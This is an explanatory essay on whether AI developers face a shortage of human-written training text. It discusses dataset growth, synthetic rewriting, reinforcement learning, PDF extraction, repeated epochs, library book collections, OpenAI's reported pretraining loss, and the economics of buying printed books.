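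Training sets have grown roughly as fast as predicted. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024. A year later, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gave a total of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, which is 2.4 times as many and one of the largest totals any developer has disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown faster, at 3.7-fold a year. The table gives estimates of when a single training set would be as large as the whole stock, starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens.

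| Stock of text | If datasets grow 2.5-fold a year | If datasets grow 3.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens (low estimate) | Mid-2026 | Early 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens (central estimate) | Second half of 2027 | End of 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens (high estimate) | End of 2028 | Late 2027 |

By this rough estimate, the shortage might come a little before 2028. But Qwen3's total includes trillions of tokens that earlier models wrote, so the table overstates how fast developers are using up human text.

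The biggest American developers may be closer to using up the available text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Amodei, and his co-author Han estimate that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. Epoch calculated in 2024 that overtraining on that scale would exhaust the stock of usable text in 2025. Patel and Han also compare a frontier model to a container ship carrying hundreds of trillions of tokens, though they meant this as an illustration, not a count. If they are even roughly right, some companies have already trained on most of the text that Epoch thought usable.

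Epoch itself stopped treating the predicted shortage as a serious obstacle. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Under the square-root rule, they would need about 32 times as much text. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, that would be more than 1,100 trillion, above even the high estimate of the stock of text. Epoch expected synthetic data, images, audio and video to make up the difference. In 2023, according to Villalobos and colleagues, Amodei had estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

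### Rewriting text

The simplest way to get more training data from a text is to have a model rewrite it. A developer gives the model a passage and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers, then trains on both versions. The facts still come from a human source, which lowers the risk of model collapse.

Rewriting text takes little compute compared with training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. Suppose a model with eight billion parameters rewrites text for one with 70 billion. Writing each token takes about 16 billion operations, and reading the original takes about as many. Training the larger model on each rewritten token takes about 420 billion, so rewriting adds about 8% to the compute needed to use the text.

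The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested the method on encyclopedia text for *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its model of that name. It kept the amount of training the same and measured how many short factual questions each model answered correctly:

- **The original text, ten times:** 23.8%.
- **One rewritten version, ten times:** 27.4%.
- **Ten rewritten versions, once each:** 28.9%.

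Training on a fact in different wordings evidently helps a model learn it better than training on the same sentence again. This makes a scanned book more valuable to its owner, who can rewrite its text in ten different ways.

Rewriting doesn't remove the need for human text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on only rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and models trained on model-written textbooks did noticeably worse in many subjects.

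A rewriting model can also introduce mistakes, and it can't supply facts that the original lacks. Patel and Han assume that the large laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they did not test how far it can expand a body of text before performance suffers. Nobody outside those companies knows what share of the training data for Claude or GPT is synthetic.

### Problems with checkable answers

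Reinforcement learning needs even less new text. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final number against the correct answer or run the code.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

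advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which four are right. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software raises the probability of the right answers and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

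DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

OpenAI's models show a similar effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with equal pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautioned that the figure might not hold for closed models like Claude.

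If it does hold, a complete halt in pretraining would have slowed progress by roughly half. But reinforcement learning starts from what the pretrained model already knows. Practice at algebra, for example, won't teach a model who published a particular seed catalogue in 1931. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as the stage that lets the model access it.

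### Text inside PDFs

Developers used to skip most of the PDFs on the web because a PDF records where characters sit on a page, but often not their reading order. Columns, tables and footnotes come out scrambled. Some PDFs are only photographs of paper, like Anthropic's scans before text recognition.

Models that can read images have made these files usable. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released olmOCR, which converts a million pages to text for less than $200, or about six cents for a 300-page book. A company that kept its page images could convert three million books of that length again for under $200,000 and remove many of the recognition errors in its first attempt.

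In September 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released FinePDFs, a free collection of about three trillion tokens from 475 million documents. The documents average about 6,300 tokens, almost five times the length of an average web page in the Pile. The collection is almost ten times as large as three million printed books of ordinary length, which contain about 315 billion tokens. Alibaba also got trillions of tokens for Qwen3 by running an image-reading model over PDFs and similar documents.

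PDFs are also more like books in content than most web pages are, since people use the format for manuals, theses and official reports. But a crawler can collect only the PDFs that are online, and few publishers post books they still sell.

### Getting more from each repetition

Muennighoff and colleagues had found that text loses much of its value after about four epochs. Later experiments suggest that this depends on how the developer trains the model.

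Kim and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), asked how a developer should train a model with plenty of computing power but only 200 million tokens of text, the equivalent of about 1,250 books. They increased weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling a model's parameters towards zero, to about 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With both changes, they matched the results the ordinary method would get from about five times as much text. Running several models at once takes more computing power, but they could train a single model one-eighth the size of the group to imitate it and keep 83% of the benefit from averaging.

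In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained models to fill in words hidden at random, rather than predict the next word. Each epoch hides different words, so the same page becomes a new exercise. They found that text kept nearly all its value for up to 100 epochs, and they estimated R*, the constant for how slowly repeated text loses value, at around 500. In Muennighoff's formula, 100 billion tokens read 100 times would then be worth about 9 trillion tokens of new text. With R* at 15, they would be worth at most 1.6 trillion, however many times they were read.

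These experiments were small, and the fill-in models needed much more computing to overtake ordinary ones. For models of commercial size, Patel and Han cite evidence that repeating the best text dozens of times in training gives worse results than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

### Free books from libraries

Harvard's Institutional Books is the largest recent addition to the supply of free book text. The first release, in June 2025, had 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, about three-quarters as much text as three million ordinary printed books. Its volumes average about 246,000 tokens each, compared with 160,000 per book in Books3, probably in part because text with scanning errors or in less common languages breaks into more tokens.

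Google had scanned the books years earlier, so Harvard mainly had to check which were out of copyright, remove duplicates and clean up the text. Fewer than half the volumes are in English, and the collection has more volumes from the nineteenth century than from any other period.

The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and other groups released the same month, is a successor to the Pile that leaves out the pirated books. It holds eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including old books, research papers, computer code and government documents, all either out of copyright or under a licence that allows free reuse. The groups trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion, and found them competitive with Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. This is good evidence that a developer can build a small model that is respectable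 by 2023 standards without using anyone's work against their wishes. It is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which train on far more data.

Both collections are weakest in modern books, which second-hand bookshops have in large numbers. In the United States in 2026, copyright has expired on books published through 1930, and on some later ones whose owners didn't renew it. A medical textbook from 1880 doesn't cover antibiotics, and no book that old explains how to program a computer or repair a modern car. Old prose is also a poor model for a business email.

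### What OpenAI's falling loss says about data

The most direct evidence on whether pretraining had stalled came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of how well its pretrained models predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. He regards most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing a predictor trained on a very large body of text.

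His measure, log-perplexity, is another name for the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct token. A token given a probability of 40% contributes 0.92. The table shows the values that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports, converted to geometric mean probabilities.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
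|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate but takes less than one at the later rate.

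Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Sutskever gave his "peak data" warning in the middle of this slow period, and a shortage of text is one possible explanation for the slowdown.

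A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had trouble building larger models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research arriving at once, and the model's timing fits the date of the bend. If this explanation is right, the fast decline may not last, because part of it came from a backlog of delayed progress.

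In either case, the loss began to fall again although the web had not suddenly grown. This rules out the strong version of the 2024 fears, that pretraining would stop improving once developers had used up the internet's text, but it doesn't show why the loss fell. In Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, the loss falls when a developer adds parameters or text. A better training method or a better choice of text can also lower it. OpenAI did not report how much each of these contributed. Raschka wanted the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least have separated the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

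The choice of test text matters even more for books. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code. A developer who trains on a larger share of code should get a lower loss on that test, whether or not the model predicts a novel or a history of canals any better. Don't Worry About the Vase also objects that there was little test text and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. That change could distort the comparison with GPT-4, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 if the later models all divide text the same way.

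On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. So pretraining has kept improving at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI.

Patel and Han offer better evidence on data, though from much smaller models. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest computing budget, models trained on the 2025 text needed one-twelfth as much computing to reach the same score as models trained on the 2019 text. Improvements in model design over the same six years cut the computing needed only to about a quarter.

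The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train on about six billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had nine billion. If the runs were close to that length, no model ran out of text, and nearly all of the twelvefold gain came from choosing better text.

Gopher's training run was more than 50,000 times as large, and Patel and Han themselves warn that selection may matter less at such sizes. Bad text takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can absorb almost everything, so its developer may gain more from adding text than from selecting it carefully.

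### Why companies still buy books

A shortage of tokens is a poor explanation for the book orders of 2025 and 2026. A company that only needed more text could have downloaded FinePDFs or had a model rewrite the text it already owned.

Quality is a better reason, and the twelvefold gain from choosing text shows how much it can matter. But developers can now get it more cheaply by filtering web pages more carefully and having a model tidy up the badly written ones. A model can't easily write prose that doesn't sound like a model, though, so this rewriting probably spreads the model's habits through the training data. A developer who cares about style therefore still has some reason to want text that a person wrote and an editor corrected.

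The best-supported explanation for buying books is that they contain specialist knowledge. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates improvements in the quality of data from improvements in its coverage, meaning knowledge and skills that the existing data lacks. Rewriting, repetition and reinforcement learning help a model learn more from existing data, while a book that nobody has put online adds knowledge that this data lacks. The buyers' long lists of unrelated titles also fit this explanation.

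The benefit to customers is harder to judge. Current models can look up facts on the web, so they don't need to memorise as many as GPT-3 did. But a web search can't find what exists only on paper, and a model trained on nothing about a subject may not search for the right things.

Legal safety explains why a company would buy printed books rather than download pirated copies, but training on the Common Pile would be safer still. A company that buys recent books accepts some legal risk to get recent knowledge.

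Three million books at $10 each, including scanning, cost $30 million. For a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run, the books are worth buying if they improve the model as much as 3% more computing would. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The same purchase would be 0.03% of a $100 billion investment, and all 130 million books at that price would be 1.3%. At these prices, a company can buy books on a reasonable guess that they help, without strong evidence, and find out later which ones were worth having.
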